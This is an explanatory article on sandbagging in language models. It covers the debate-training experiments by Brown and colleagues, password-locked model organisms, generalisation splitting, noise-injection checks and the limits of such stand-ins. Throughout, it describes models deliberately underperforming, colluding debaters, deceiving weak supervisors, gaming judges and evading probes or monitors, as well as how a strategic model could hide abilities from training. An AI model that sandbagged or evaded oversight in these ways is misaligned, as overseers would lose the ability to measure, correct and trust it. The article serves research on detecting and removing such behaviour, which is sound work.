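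Where a model does have that room, the damage can be worse than delay. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, trained sandbagging models on mathematics, science and competitive coding under supervisors weaker than the models themselves. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes models that learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised the reward but not accuracy, and reports that almost none of these runs improved at all on Olympiad mathematics. In the theory's terms, J falls as the model learns what the judge will accept, so it is no longer a fixed property of the judge. Once J reaches zero, further training can't bring the ability back.

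When Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the weak supervisor's own demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning, the models recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder. Brown and colleagues did not test this first fine-tuning stage. If it raised the critic's starting point well above 8%, the judge's strength might matter much less.

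## Testing two debaters trained against each other

The critic in that experiment faced a fixed opponent, but in their second experiment Brown and colleagues trained both debaters. Accuracy recovered more slowly on health questions than on other questions, as you would expect if the debaters were resisting training. But the debaters were bad at holding back, and the researchers concluded that most of the delay had another cause.

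### How the debates ran

Both debaters shared the weights of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already been fine-tuned to argue for wrong answers on every subject without revealing that it meant to be wrong. The system prompt, which a model reads before each question, contained an instruction to choose A on health questions and answer normally on all others. This instruction was a plain order in half of the main runs and part of the misaligned role in the other half.

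Training therefore had to overcome both the habit of answering wrongly on every subject, which was in the weights, and the instruction to choose A on health questions, which was in the prompt.

In each debate, the critic rebutted the proposer's answer and gave its own. In longer debates, both debaters then read the exchange so far, reasoned again, and kept or changed their answers. The judge, which was not trained, was either the answer-key rule or another Qwen3 model in one of several sizes.

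The researchers trained the debaters with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. It raises or lowers the probability of everything a debater wrote in proportion to r − b, where r is the debater's reward and b is the running average reward for its role. It can penalise a debater that makes the same mistake in every answer to a question, because it doesn't score those answers against each other as GRPO does. The researchers also tried variants of GRPO but found REINFORCE slightly more stable.

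Each run had 256 steps of 128 debates, with health questions at their natural share of about 14%. Every five steps, the researchers tested the debaters on held-out questions, half of them about health.

Splitting the test questions this way helps distinguish failed training from resistance to training. If accuracy stays low on both sets, the training isn't working. If it rises only on the non-health questions, the training works but something preserves the behaviour on health questions. The model could be resisting deliberately, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

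### What recovered

On non-health questions, accuracy recovered towards the score of the model without the wrong-answer fine-tuning. On health questions, it recovered much more slowly. Adding rounds of debate reduced the recovery slightly on non-health questions and more on health questions.

The fine-tuned model started near chance, about 25% on four-option questions. A model that always avoided the right answer would have scored close to zero, so this one still gave many right answers that training could reinforce. The strongly locked models of Jang and colleagues, by contrast, produced too few successes to learn from.

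A debater that obeyed the order to choose A would also score about 25% on health questions if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. So a low score doesn't show whether a debater is obedient or confused, and the researchers had to read the transcripts to find out.

Two details of the measurement limit what we can conclude from the effect of longer debates. First, each curve averages eight runs, one for each combination of four judges and two phrasings of the instruction, a misaligned role and a plain order. The average doesn't show whether the role made the debaters harder to train than the order did, and no combination was repeated. Second, the researchers scored each debater on its final answer. In a long debate, the critic has several chances to talk the proposer out of a right answer, so part of the loss in performance may have arisen during the debate. Kenton and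 colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the proposer's first solution, and they found that an extra turn helped when the judge was weakened.

### Whether the debaters colluded

The researchers suspected early on that the debaters were colluding. Each extra turn gives the debaters another chance to agree on a wrong answer and to turn the judge against whichever debater was slower to commit to it. That would explain why longer debates did more harm on health questions.

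Brown and colleagues explain in their companion post that two copies of one model are in a good position to collude. The copies are likely to share goals if those goals come from training rather than from their prompts. They could coordinate through hidden messages, or without any messages if each expects the other to reason as it does. They didn't need to coordinate in either way in this experiment because the prompt told both of them to choose A.

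Brown and colleagues rejected this explanation because the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others. Two debaters that reliably followed the instruction would have agreed on A every time.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, though, because accurate debaters agree more often anyway. Suppose each debater answers independently with accuracy a, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The two then agree with probability

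a² + (1 − a)²/3

which is about 65% at an accuracy of 80% and 33% at an accuracy of 50%. Agreement would therefore be lower on health questions even if the debaters colluded now and then. A sharper measure would be how often both choose A when A is wrong, compared with how often each would be expected to do so on its own.

The transcripts provide better evidence that the debaters did not collude successfully. The debaters often revealed their reasons for choosing a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. The researchers had an AI model tag features of a large number of debates without telling it about the instruction, then compared the tags with the rewards. Choosing the answer that the instruction called for was more strongly associated with a penalty than choosing some other wrong answer. The debaters also obeyed the instruction less and less as training went on.

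The leaks may also explain why the choice of judge made little difference here, although it mattered a lot for the single critic. Even a weak judge can mark down a debater that gives itself away. The rule-based judges in the first experiment, by contrast, let deferrals pass at random, whatever the critic wrote.

In one set of runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues tried something close to ordering two debaters to collude. They told the proposer to answer wrongly and the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. At first the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debates.

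In those runs, the critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training never corrected this. But the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposer is wrong, so following this half of its instruction could increase its reward. Defending a wrong solution would have reduced its reward.

### Changing the mix of questions

Recovery may also have been slow because a single reward at the end of a long exchange was too sparse. This could account for the slightly lower recovery on non-health questions in longer debates. It doesn't by itself explain why recovery on health questions lagged so far behind, since debates on both kinds of question had the same length and reward.

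The third explanation is that learning to answer well on one set of questions had stopped improving the other. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. It predicts that the recovery on each set will depend on how often that set appears in training, which the researchers could test by changing the mix. They compared the natural 14% share of health questions with an even mix and with no health questions at all, and ran each mix with and without the instruction:

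- With the instruction and the natural mix, health accuracy lagged as before.
- With the instruction and an even mix, both sets recovered at the same rate.
- With the instruction and no health questions, health accuracy rose only a little.
- Without the instruction, both sets recovered quickly under every mix. Even training with no health questions restored health accuracy almost completely.

A simple model helps to show what each of these results contributes. Let s be the share of health questions in training, and let t be the transfer between the sets, from 0 (an improvement on one set does nothing for the other) to 1 (it helps both equally). If all debates are equally instructive, the two sets improve at rates proportional to

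health: s + t(1 − s)

other questions: (1 − s) + ts

The table compares full transfer with an invented value of 10%.

| Health share in training | Both sets, t = 1 | Health, t = 0.1 | Other questions, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 14% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Full transfer makes the mix irrelevant, which is the pattern without the instruction. Low transfer reproduces the pattern with it.

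In this model, an even mix gives equal rates whatever the value of t, so the even-mix result, which Brown and colleagues describe as striking, doesn't measure transfer. The evidence about transfer comes mainly from the runs with no health questions. The even-mix result does suggest that the debaters were not protecting their behaviour on health questions effectively. If they had been good at holding back, a health debate would have taught them less than a debate on another subject, and health accuracy would have lagged even in an even mix, but it didn't.

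A simpler possible explanation for why health accuracy stayed low in those runs is that the debaters were following the prompt. On non-health questions, they were wrong only out of habit, while on health questions the prompt also told them to underperform. Training on non-health questions could remove the habit everywhere while leaving that instruction in place. It might even strengthen the debaters' tendency to follow the prompt, because the same instruction told them to answer non-health questions normally.

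The result from the even mix is evidence that this reading is incomplete. If every debate weakened a shared habit, performance on the non-health questions should have recovered quickly under any mix. Brown and colleagues report that with an even mix, performance on both sets improved at a similarly slow rate. This suggests that health debates did little for the other questions too, so transfer failed in both directions. The evidence that health debates didn't help the other questions is indirect, and a run on health questions alone, with the instruction in place, would test this properly.

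Changes in the mix don't fully explain the effect of longer debates. Brown and colleagues suggest that longer transcripts make the health debates less like the others, which widens the split. But each curve in the comparison of mixes averages over two debate lengths, so it can't show whether transfer shrinks as rounds are added.

A general slowdown could produce the same pattern. Suppose that no learning transfers between the sets, that training closes a share 1 − e^(−kn) of the gap after n debates on a set, and that longer debates halve the learning rate k. If kn falls from 4 to 2 on the non-health questions, their recovery drops from 98% to 86%. Health questions get about a sixth as many debates, so their recovery drops from 49% to 28%. They lose more because training has closed less of their gap. A sparse reward and a constant amount of splitting would therefore be enough to produce the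 pattern.

### How generalisation splitting works

Training a model on half of a dataset normally improves it on the other half as well. Generalisation splitting is a failure of this carry-over that occurs because the model thinks differently on one set of questions. In the debates, it would work like this:

1. On a history question, the debater reasons about history and answers. When it is right and wins, training strengthens the path from that kind of reasoning to a right answer.
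2. On a health question, the debater first reasons about the order to underperform.
3. Everything it writes afterwards follows from that reasoning, which is absent from the history debates. The improvement from step 1 doesn't reach this far, and the debater gives a wrong answer, though not necessarily the A it was told to give.
4. The judge penalises it and training corrects it. But the correction applies mainly to health debates, which make up only 14% of the total.

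Brown and colleagues state this more generally. Let X and Y be two sets of situations (here, the non-health and health questions), A the behaviour that training should produce (answering correctly), and B something the model does first, but only in Y (reasoning about the instruction and trying to carry it out). Ordinarily, reinforcing X, …, A also makes Y, …, A more likely, and vice versa. B splits the two sets if reinforcing X, …, A doesn't make Y, …, B, …, A more likely, and if the model seldom skips B in Y.

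On this account, a debater can preserve a bad behaviour just by trying to sandbag, even if it sandbags poorly. The debaters made mistakes, lost reward and changed in response, yet their health answers improved only slowly.

It isn't yet clear whether training on history fails to improve the debater on health questions or improves it in a way that stays hidden. The debater may get better at health questions too, but only when it answers without first thinking about the instruction to underperform. The researchers suggest that "generalisation suppression" might then be a better name, but they have not explored this possibility. It would be easy to test by taking the debaters trained on no health questions, deleting the instruction, and asking them about health. A jump in accuracy would mean that the improvement had carried over and the prompt was hiding it. The practical problem would remain,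 because a developer whose model underperforms without being told to has no instruction to delete.

The researchers also tested whether any distinctive opening would split the sets. They had the debaters write haikus whenever a health question came up and then answer normally, but this did not have the same effect. Brown and colleagues infer that the answer has to depend on the earlier reasoning, perhaps because the model attends to that reasoning as relevant when it chooses an answer. They say they cannot precisely define this dependence.

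The haiku result fits poorly with two of their other suggestions. Their informal explanation of splitting is that thoughts of sandbagging put the model in an unfamiliar part of its input space, but a haiku does that too. They also attribute the effect of longer debates partly to differences in style, and a haiku is a large difference in style. The obvious difference between the two conditions is that the sandbagging debaters are told to do the opposite of what training rewards. A better control would have the debaters argue for the most tempting wrong option on health questions before giving their real answer. The answer would then depend on the earlier reasoning, but the debaters wouldn't be told to get it wrong.

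### The comparison with Sleeper Agents

The closest precedent Brown and colleagues know of is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, which studied backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. According to Jang and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned models to have backdoors, then tried to remove them with reinforcement learning on inputs that lacked the trigger, and largely failed.

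The debate runs with no health questions follow the same pattern, with health as the trigger. In both cases, the model behaves well on everything included in training but keeps the unwanted behaviour on inputs that training leaves out.

The debate experiment also shows that transfer can fail even when training sometimes includes the trigger, as it did in the natural mix. It also provides indirect evidence of a failure in both directions. The split came from a prompt and disappeared when the researchers removed the instruction, whereas Hubinger's team had to train the backdoor into the weights. Using a prompt makes splitting easier to study, but it makes the debate result weaker evidence about models whose unwanted behaviour is in their weights.

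### How far the conclusion reaches

Brown and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they take their results as initial evidence. Their second experiment gives this only modest support. The choice of judge had little effect, and generalisation splitting is not specific to debate. A single model given the same instruction and trained with an answer key might show it just as clearly. The effect of extra rounds is stronger evidence that debate makes exploration hacking worse, but it has several possible causes. The researchers also point out that debate need not delay rewards. A developer could hold a debate about each step of a long task instead of waiting for the task to end.

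The experiment's main limitation as evidence about sandbagging is that the instruction stayed in the prompt, where the debaters could learn to ignore it. Kenton and colleagues saw their proposer do this, but their instruction applied to every problem. All the reasoning they rewarded therefore came after the instruction, and there was no separate set of ordinary problems that the model could learn to treat differently. In their single-debater runs with the weakened judge, they estimate that the model took about 20% of the training steps to learn to disregard the instruction. Generalisation splitting would predict both the full recovery in their experiment and the slow recovery on health questions in this one.

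It is not yet known whether a lock in the weights would split the sets in the same way. Jang and colleagues trained some of their locked models on a mix of targeted and non-targeted tasks. These models maintained or improved their performance on the non-targeted tasks but did not recover on the targeted ones. This result is consistent with generalisation splitting, but also with the older explanation that the models produced too few successes on the targeted tasks. A team could try to distinguish between these explanations by varying the training mix for several kinds of lock. The four kinds that Tan and colleagues built would suit this test because the model keeps its accuracy when text in the prompt switches the lock off.

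The model's size and the choice of task probably made the debaters easier to correct. A more capable debater might not leak its reasons, which would leave the judge less to penalise. In their companion post, Brown and colleagues warn that penalising clumsy attempts can also teach a model to make subtler ones, although the falling obedience in their runs suggests that this wasn't the main effect there. Multiple-choice questions also help training, because a model will hit on the right answer by chance far more often than on an exact description of a flaw.

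Brown and colleagues say that they have not considered every possible explanation and that generalisation splitting may not be the best one. They also don't regard the even mix as a realistic remedy, because using it requires knowing which questions the debaters were sandbagging on.

If the explanation is right, one proposed countermeasure may not work. Redwood Research worries about critics that almost never mention useful flaws, and suggests training them aggressively to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about. This works only if the critics also get better at pointing out flaws that people don't know about. A critic that reasons about holding back only when it encounters a flaw it is trying to hide could become excellent at finding the inserted flaws and still not report the others.

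## Finding out why a capability did or did not return

An accuracy score doesn't show why a hidden ability stayed hidden. The critic may never have mentioned a flaw, the judge may have ignored the flaws the critic mentioned, or training may have corrected the critic only on questions it had already seen. In their companion post, Brown and colleagues split the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five stages, each dependent on the one before, so the behaviour survives if any stage fails. Either deliberate action by the model or an ordinary fault in the training setup can cause such a failure.

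### The five stages and how to measure them

To correct deliberate underperformance, training must give the model opportunities to underperform. Researchers can check this by counting the training debates in which they expect the model to hold back. A critic that conceals one kind of flaw has an opportunity only when the proposer's answer contains that flaw. If the proposer never writes code with the vulnerability that the critic would conceal, training cannot correct the concealment, however many coding debates it includes.

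The model must then sometimes deviate, for example by naming a flaw it normally conceals. Researchers measure the slip rate, the share of these debates in which it does so. When two copies of one model debate, both probably avoid the same subjects, so neither prompts the other to slip. Slips are harder to count when nobody knows the best answer. Redwood Research describes a model that doesn't know which of ten approaches works best, picks one and never tries the others, so that training can't compare them. Researchers would then have to measure how varied the model's approaches are.

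A slip must also change the reward. To measure this, researchers compare the average reward for slipping with the average reward for holding back on the same questions. If the two are close, the judge may be too weak to recognise a real flaw when the critic names it. Brown and colleagues sum up this stage as the covariance between the reward and the behaviour. If p is the slip rate and Δ is the difference in average reward, the covariance between reward and slipping is

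p(1 − p)Δ

The value of p(1 − p)Δ is about 0.008 for a critic that slips 1% of the time (p = 0.01) in front of a good judge (Δ = 0.8). It is almost the same for a critic that slips half the time (p = 0.5) in front of a judge that barely notices (Δ = 0.03). Researchers therefore need to report p and Δ separately.

The reward must then change the model. Researchers can take a transcript in which the critic named a flaw and won, and measure the probability the model assigns to that critique before and after the next training steps. If the probability doesn't rise, the training algorithm has failed to reinforce the critique. This is more likely in long debates, because a single verdict has to cover every statement. Two common settings can also suppress the change: clipping, which limits how far one batch of debates can move the model, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which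 helps preserve that model's behaviour.

Finally, the change must carry over to situations outside the training data. Researchers can check this by comparing accuracy on the targeted questions used in training with accuracy on held-out ones. In debate, the change may also fail to carry over between roles, because the model has a different prompt in each. It may learn to answer health questions correctly as proposer and still overlook false health claims as critic, so researchers should test both roles.

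These measurements will rarely give a clear yes or no. If each of the five stages passes on half of the corrective pressure it receives, only about 3% (1/32) gets through all of them, even though no stage looks broken. Comparing each measurement with the same one from an unlocked model, or from non-targeted questions, is more informative than looking for a stage that has failed outright.

### Tracing the slow recovery in the two-debater experiment

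Before they had written the framework down, Brown and colleagues followed much the same steps to explain why their two debaters recovered so slowly on health questions. They knew the debaters had opportunities because they had put health questions in the training data. The leaks in the transcripts counted as slips, and the judges' penalties for them showed that slips changed the reward. Falling obedience showed that the reward was changing the model. That left carry-over as the explanation, and the results of changing the mix of training questions supported it.

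The weakest step is inferring successful correction from falling obedience. Brown and colleagues count a clumsy attempt to mislead as a slip, as when a debater defends a wrong answer by appealing to a mysterious protocol and the judge marks it down. This penalty discourages the attempt but doesn't show the debater the right answer. Suppose a debater chooses A on 90% of health questions and training cuts this to 40%, with its other choices spread over B, C and D regardless of the truth. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, its accuracy is 25% both before and after training, even though its obedience has fallen by more than half.

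Penalties that only steered the debaters away from A could therefore have caused some of the delay. They can't explain all of it, because with an even mix of questions, health accuracy rose as fast as accuracy on the other questions. But the possibility is a reason to record obedience and accuracy separately.

Brown and colleagues say they took a long time to form and test these hypotheses, even though they had chosen the hidden behaviour and controlled how often it came up. They call this control "an unfair advantage" over anyone diagnosing a real model.

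### Failures that mislead

Several different outcomes can produce the same disappointing score. For example, a proposer might start at 30% on targeted questions without its password and 90% with it, with the judge accepting 40% of its answers. The table gives invented results after debate training.

| What happened | Accuracy on training questions, no password | Accuracy on held-out questions, no password | Accuracy on held-out questions, with password | Training answers the judge accepts |
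|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability returned | 86% | 84% | 91% | 80% |
| The lock held | 31% | 30% | 90% | 41% |
| The model lost the ability | 31% | 29% | 38% | 42% |
| The model memorised answers | 85% | 36% | 90% | 78% |
| The model learned to please the judge | 33% | 31% | 89% | 85% |

If a capability does not return after debate training, the lock may have held or the model may have lost the ability. To find out which, researchers need to use the password again after the debates. If the score with the password has fallen since the acceptance test, debate training may have damaged the ability, or the model may have learned to ignore the password. The acceptance test should already have ruled out damage from the lock itself. To tell the two remaining explanations apart, researchers can fine-tune a spare copy of the model on a few demonstrations, and do the same to a model that never had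 the ability. If the spare copy improves much faster, that suggests the ability was still there.

A fault in the training can also look like a successful lock. The non-targeted questions and the unlocked control should reveal the fault, but only if the unlocked model has room to improve. If that model starts near its ceiling, its curve will be flat whether or not the training works.

### Successes that mislead

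Debate training may raise accuracy by teaching the ability afresh instead of releasing the hidden one. If the model's score without the password ends up above its score with it, as happened when Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Oak, the model has learned something new. Smaller amounts of new learning are harder to spot. One easy check uses the questions that researchers discarded while building the organism because the original model couldn't answer them. A lock can't hide an ability the model never had, so any gain on these questions beyond lucky guesses must be new learning. If accuracy rises as much on these questions as on those the original model could answer, the training is probably teaching. If it rises only on the questions the original model could answer, the hidden ability has probably returned.

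The debater may also have learned to please the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how large this effect can be without an opponent. A model with four billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and was trained to favour the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured accuracy with a separate answer key that was not used in training.

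Let a be the debater's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aM

which can't be more than 1 − a. A debater with 90% accuracy can therefore open a gap of at most 10 points, but a locked debater with 30% accuracy can open one of up to 70. Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning, and a lock lowers accuracy too, so debate training on targeted questions may be similarly exposed.

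An opponent should help, since it can point out the errors. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer when a critic took part. But a critic with the same lock won't point out errors on the targeted questions. Researchers should therefore keep an answer key for held-out targeted questions and compare it with the judge's verdicts throughout training.

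A third possibility is that the sandbagging becomes subtler. When a judge penalises debaters for leaking their reasons, training might teach them to answer correctly or to leak less. Fewer leaks would suggest that the sandbagging is disappearing if accuracy also rises, but that the debaters are hiding it better if accuracy stays flat. Automated monitors and probes of a model's internal states can flag some locked models, but they can raise false alarms, and training against them may teach a model to evade them.

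A model can hold back even while its reward curve rises. Jang and colleagues distinguish a model that avoids every high-reward action, which leaves the curve flat, from one that improves but steers training towards a mediocre strategy. They also describe a model that earns a high reward while avoiding the particular behaviour the developer wanted. A critic could do this by winning debates with minor but genuine objections and never mentioning the serious flaw. Its win rate and even the accuracy of its verdicts could look good, so researchers would have to check which flaws it names.

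### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise is another way to check whether a model still has an ability. A demonstration may teach the model how to do a task, but noise contains no information about the task. If noise reliably raises performance above the level of guessing, the model probably had the ability already.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced this check in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added random numbers to a model's weights, made those numbers larger in about 100 small steps, and repeated this five times with new random numbers. They divided the highest accuracy of any altered version by the original accuracy. For a password-locked model with seven billion parameters, tested on grade-school mathematics, this ratio averaged 5.0, with a standard error of 1.7. It was 1.0 when the prompt included the password.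 Another password-locked model, tested on questions about hazardous knowledge, had a ratio of 3.1 without the password and 1.0 with it.

They also tested Mistral Large without telling it to underperform. The model worked through files that included a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noised versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning didn't mention the incentives in the note.

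The ratio can overstate how much ability has returned, partly because it uses the best of about 500 noised versions. Suppose an honest model scores 50 out of 100 and noise changes ten of its answers, with each change equally likely to add or remove a point. The best of 500 such versions will almost always gain at least eight points by luck, giving a ratio of 1.16 or more. Tice and colleagues found ratios of up to 1.14 in models that weren't sandbagging.

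A very low starting score can also inflate the ratio. One model instructed to answer wrongly had a ratio of 10.3 on multiple-choice science questions, so its original accuracy must have been below 10%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would have more than doubled its score. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the best noise setting on one set of questions, measuring accuracy on another, and counting only accuracy above chance.

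Later results have been weaker. Jang and colleagues added noise to their model that writes faulty code when it sees signs of a safety evaluation. With the signs present, its accuracy rose briefly at moderate noise levels and then collapsed, whereas it fell steadily without them. They added the noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights used in fine-tuning, which presumably held the lock. An unwanted behaviour that arose during ordinary training might not be confined to a separate set of weights.

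Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Accuracy often rose even with the password present. Redwood Research wrote in March 2025 that interfering with a model's internals had not helped in its earlier work, though it thought the approach could still succeed.

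Noise should work best when holding back is a difficult behaviour that small disturbances upset. A critic that accepts every health claim is a hard case for noise because its behaviour is so simple. If noise improves accuracy after a failed debate run, that is good evidence that the ability survived, but the ability may still be there even if accuracy doesn't improve.

### What to change before testing again

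Once researchers know which stage is weak, they can change something that affects it and repeat the run. If they change several things at once, they won't know which one worked.

If the model almost never slips into performing well, it makes sense to train it on demonstrations before debate. A few demonstrations have been enough to undo many locks, so researchers should measure accuracy after the demonstrations and again after the debates. When people can't write a whole example, Redwood Research suggests grading individual steps or editing small parts of the model's own work. In a debate, someone could rewrite one sentence of a critique and train the critic on the result.

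Demonstrations may affect only the type of question they cover. Redwood Research separates a model's general decision to hold back from its decision to hold back on a particular type of question. Training on chess games could change the general decision, or could just teach the model not to hold back at chess. If the general decision changes, recovery might spread quickly, since a model that sandbags less tries more of the behaviours it had been avoiding, and rewards for those reduce the sandbagging further. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on password-locked models was reasonably but not extremely efficient, which is some evidence against such a rapid spread. The debaters that improved on other subjects but not on health are another reason to doubt it.

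If the model has too few opportunities or its improvements don't carry over, researchers could add questions on the targeted topic, as Brown and colleagues did, or write scenarios designed to tempt the model. Rewording questions and varying the prompts may also help if the behaviour depends on surface features. For a model that holds back only when it believes the year is 2027 or later, varying the date in the prompt could be enough.

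A better judge helps when slips don't change the reward. Developers could use a stronger model or several models as the judge, but several judges help only if they make different mistakes. When Zhou had judges from three model families assess the wrong answers, they unanimously accepted 55% of them after training, up from 44% before.

Zhou did succeed by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the debater's, which cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. But that judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself. When a judge's own answer is wrong, comparing the debater's answer with it will make the judge reject the right one, and training would then pull the debater down to the judge's level. The method is therefore least useful for questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones debate is meant for.

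With an algorithm such as GRPO, larger groups help when all the attempts in a group often receive the same reward, but not when the judge consistently rewards the wrong behaviour. An alternative is to train several different models together, each on the best attempt any of them makes. Redwood Research argues that this makes holding back much harder, because all the models would have to avoid exactly the same actions. For debate, this means training critics from different developers on the best critique any of them produces.

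Researchers can also freeze one debater and train the other against it, which Buhl and colleagues list as a possible exploration guarantee. They can use a password-locked model to check whether this test would detect a missing strategy. Suppose a locked critic wins 50% of its debates against a frozen proposer, but 70% when it has the password. Its win rate without the password is then at least 20 percentage points below what it could achieve. If further training without the password leaves it at 50%, the test has failed to detect a strategy that researchers know exists, and a similar result for an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it isn't missing one.

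These changes differ in how much a developer needs to know in advance:

| Change | Weak stage it addresses | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations before debate | Deviation | Good answers on or near the hidden topic |
| More questions on the targeted topic | Opportunity, carry-over | At least a rough idea of the topic |
| Reworded questions and prompts | Deviation, carry-over | A behaviour that depends on wording |
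| Stronger or more varied judges | Reward | Judges with different blind spots |
| Larger groups | Update | An algorithm that compares attempts |
| Several different models | Deviation | Models that don't hold back in the same way |
| Further training against a fixed opponent | Deviation | A training method that can find the missing strategy |

The first two require the developer to know what the model is hiding, which a real developer probably wouldn't. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested no realistic remedy. The others don't require the developer to know the topic, but the developer would still need to test the model on the questions where it had been holding back to confirm that any of them worked.

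A developer could look for those questions indirectly. Redwood Research suggests comparing models of increasing size and looking for tasks on which performance rises and then falls. A developer could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as describing safety research as work on improving capabilities, and see whether performance changes sharply. A sharp change would give the developer a topic to add to the debates, but it wouldn't establish that the model was holding back on purpose. A model that expected such comparisons might also avoid showing a sharp change.

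## How far these models resemble a misaligned model that holds back

The debaters in these experiments held back because researchers made them. Researchers worry instead about a model that, as Redwood Research describes it, appears aligned in training but eventually takes harmful actions to gain long-term power. They can't get such a model on demand for an experiment, so they have to judge how well locked and instructed models stand in for it.

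If debate training corrects these stand-ins more easily than it would correct a misaligned model, a successful test makes debate look safer than it is. If the stand-ins are harder to correct, a failed test makes debate look worse than it is. Some of the known differences suggest that the stand-ins are easier to correct, and others suggest that they are harder.

### Reflexes and reasons

A password-locked model doesn't need a reason to underperform. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were taught when, where and how to hold back, whereas a real misaligned model might have to work this out in each situation. They place their models "somewhere between benign under-elicited models and coherently scheming models". Under-elicited models are those whose developers haven't yet brought out their full ability.

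In one respect, a reflex is harder to correct than a plan, because it leaves no scheming in the transcript for a judge to penalise and the model can repeat it with little chance of error. A model that reasons about what to hide can misjudge a question, reveal its purpose, or work out the right answer and then give it by mistake. The auditing game produced an example of each kind. In a trial round, a model called Tarun, which had learned to copy a model told to underperform, sometimes made obviously intentional errors, and the auditors caught it. Cedar, which imitated a weaker model, made no such errors. After 160 person-hours without access to training, the auditors put the chance of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar, but above 90% for all three harmless models.

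Taylor and colleagues also tested adding noise to the models' weights. The best noised version of a model prompted to sandbag typically scored about twice as high as the same model without noise, a much larger gain than in their locked models.

In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom write that locked models may be "unrealistically hard to detect" but also "unrealistically easy to elicit". Both can be true because detection depends on visible signs of intent, while elicitation depends on how firmly the behaviour is fixed. Debate training relies on both detection and elicitation. A judge can penalise a debater that reveals it is holding back, but a locked model underperforms by reflex and seldom reveals this. However, each time a locked debater slips and performs well, the reward may weaken the lock more than it would weaken a real motive to underperform.

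Some real underperformance might also be a reflex. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers could cause it by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, or through training that removes explicit refusals but leaves hidden ones. A dishonest developer could also install it to fool evaluators. A password-locked model closely resembles the models in those cases. Even a misaligned model might underperform without thinking of itself as sandbagging.

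Researchers can build model organisms that do more of the reasoning themselves. Taylor and Bloom describe one, Willow, which wasn't ready in time for the game. Its makers trained it to behave like a model instructed to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. They think Willow is more likely than Cedar to understand that it is holding back. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on invented documents that describe its situation and let it decide whether to sandbag. Neither kind has yet gone through debate training.

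### Adapting to the training

A locked model treats the same prompt in the same way until training alters its weights. A model with a goal could behave well wherever it suspects that someone is training or checking it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it might perform well on tasks with easily verified answers and keep sandbagging on others. A critic that did this would name every flaw the developers had planted but leave out flaws that only it could find, so its scores would improve on every question the developers could mark. Since locked models don't do this, tests on them make debate look better than it is.

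Brown and colleagues list four other ways a model could use knowledge of how training works to hold back. It could hold back only when it really matters, which gives training fewer chances to correct it. It could choose a strategy that is easy to carry out without slips. It could combine holding back with something the judge rewards. And it could try to arrange its own thinking so that corrections don't spread. They think the last is unlikely to be a problem, because a model skilled enough to manage it would probably not have slipped to begin with.

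Debate is most vulnerable to a model that holds back and is rewarded for it. Brown and colleagues describe a model that exploits the judge's weaknesses only when it has held back successfully, so the reward reinforces holding back. For example, a critic could hide a serious flaw and use all its persuasive tricks on a trivial one. Whenever it let the serious flaw slip, it would argue badly and lose. None of the locks described so far makes a model's persuasiveness depend on concealment in this way.

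A strategic model could adapt only so far, because it carries no memory from one debate to the next and so can't change its plan after a loss. It has to reach the same decision in every debate from the prompt and its current weights, which training keeps changing. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater can also gain by trying to win while the other holds back. Brown and colleagues expect that the success of holding back in self-play will depend largely on whether either debater ever fails to hold back.

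Ryd and colleagues also tested a model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor. The Decoder reports that their two-stage method, demonstrations from a weak supervisor followed by reinforcement learning, worked on this model too. The demonstrations weakened its ability to exploit the reward. But the model had learned to deceive before the countermeasure began, so the result doesn't cover a model that expects the demonstrations and plays along with them.

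### Abilities that nobody has seen

Researchers know that a locked model has a hidden ability because they measured it or put it there. Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which this could make their password-locked models unlike models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons:

- The lock may be a simple rule that checks for a password, while a real model's behaviour could depend on context in much more complicated ways.
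- The weak model that supplied the locked answers had itself learned to imitate the strong model. This gave reinforcement learning something to work with, and real models might never show the ability at all.
- The strong behaviour came from training on that very task, so it may lie closer to the surface than an ability that nobody has trained the model to use.

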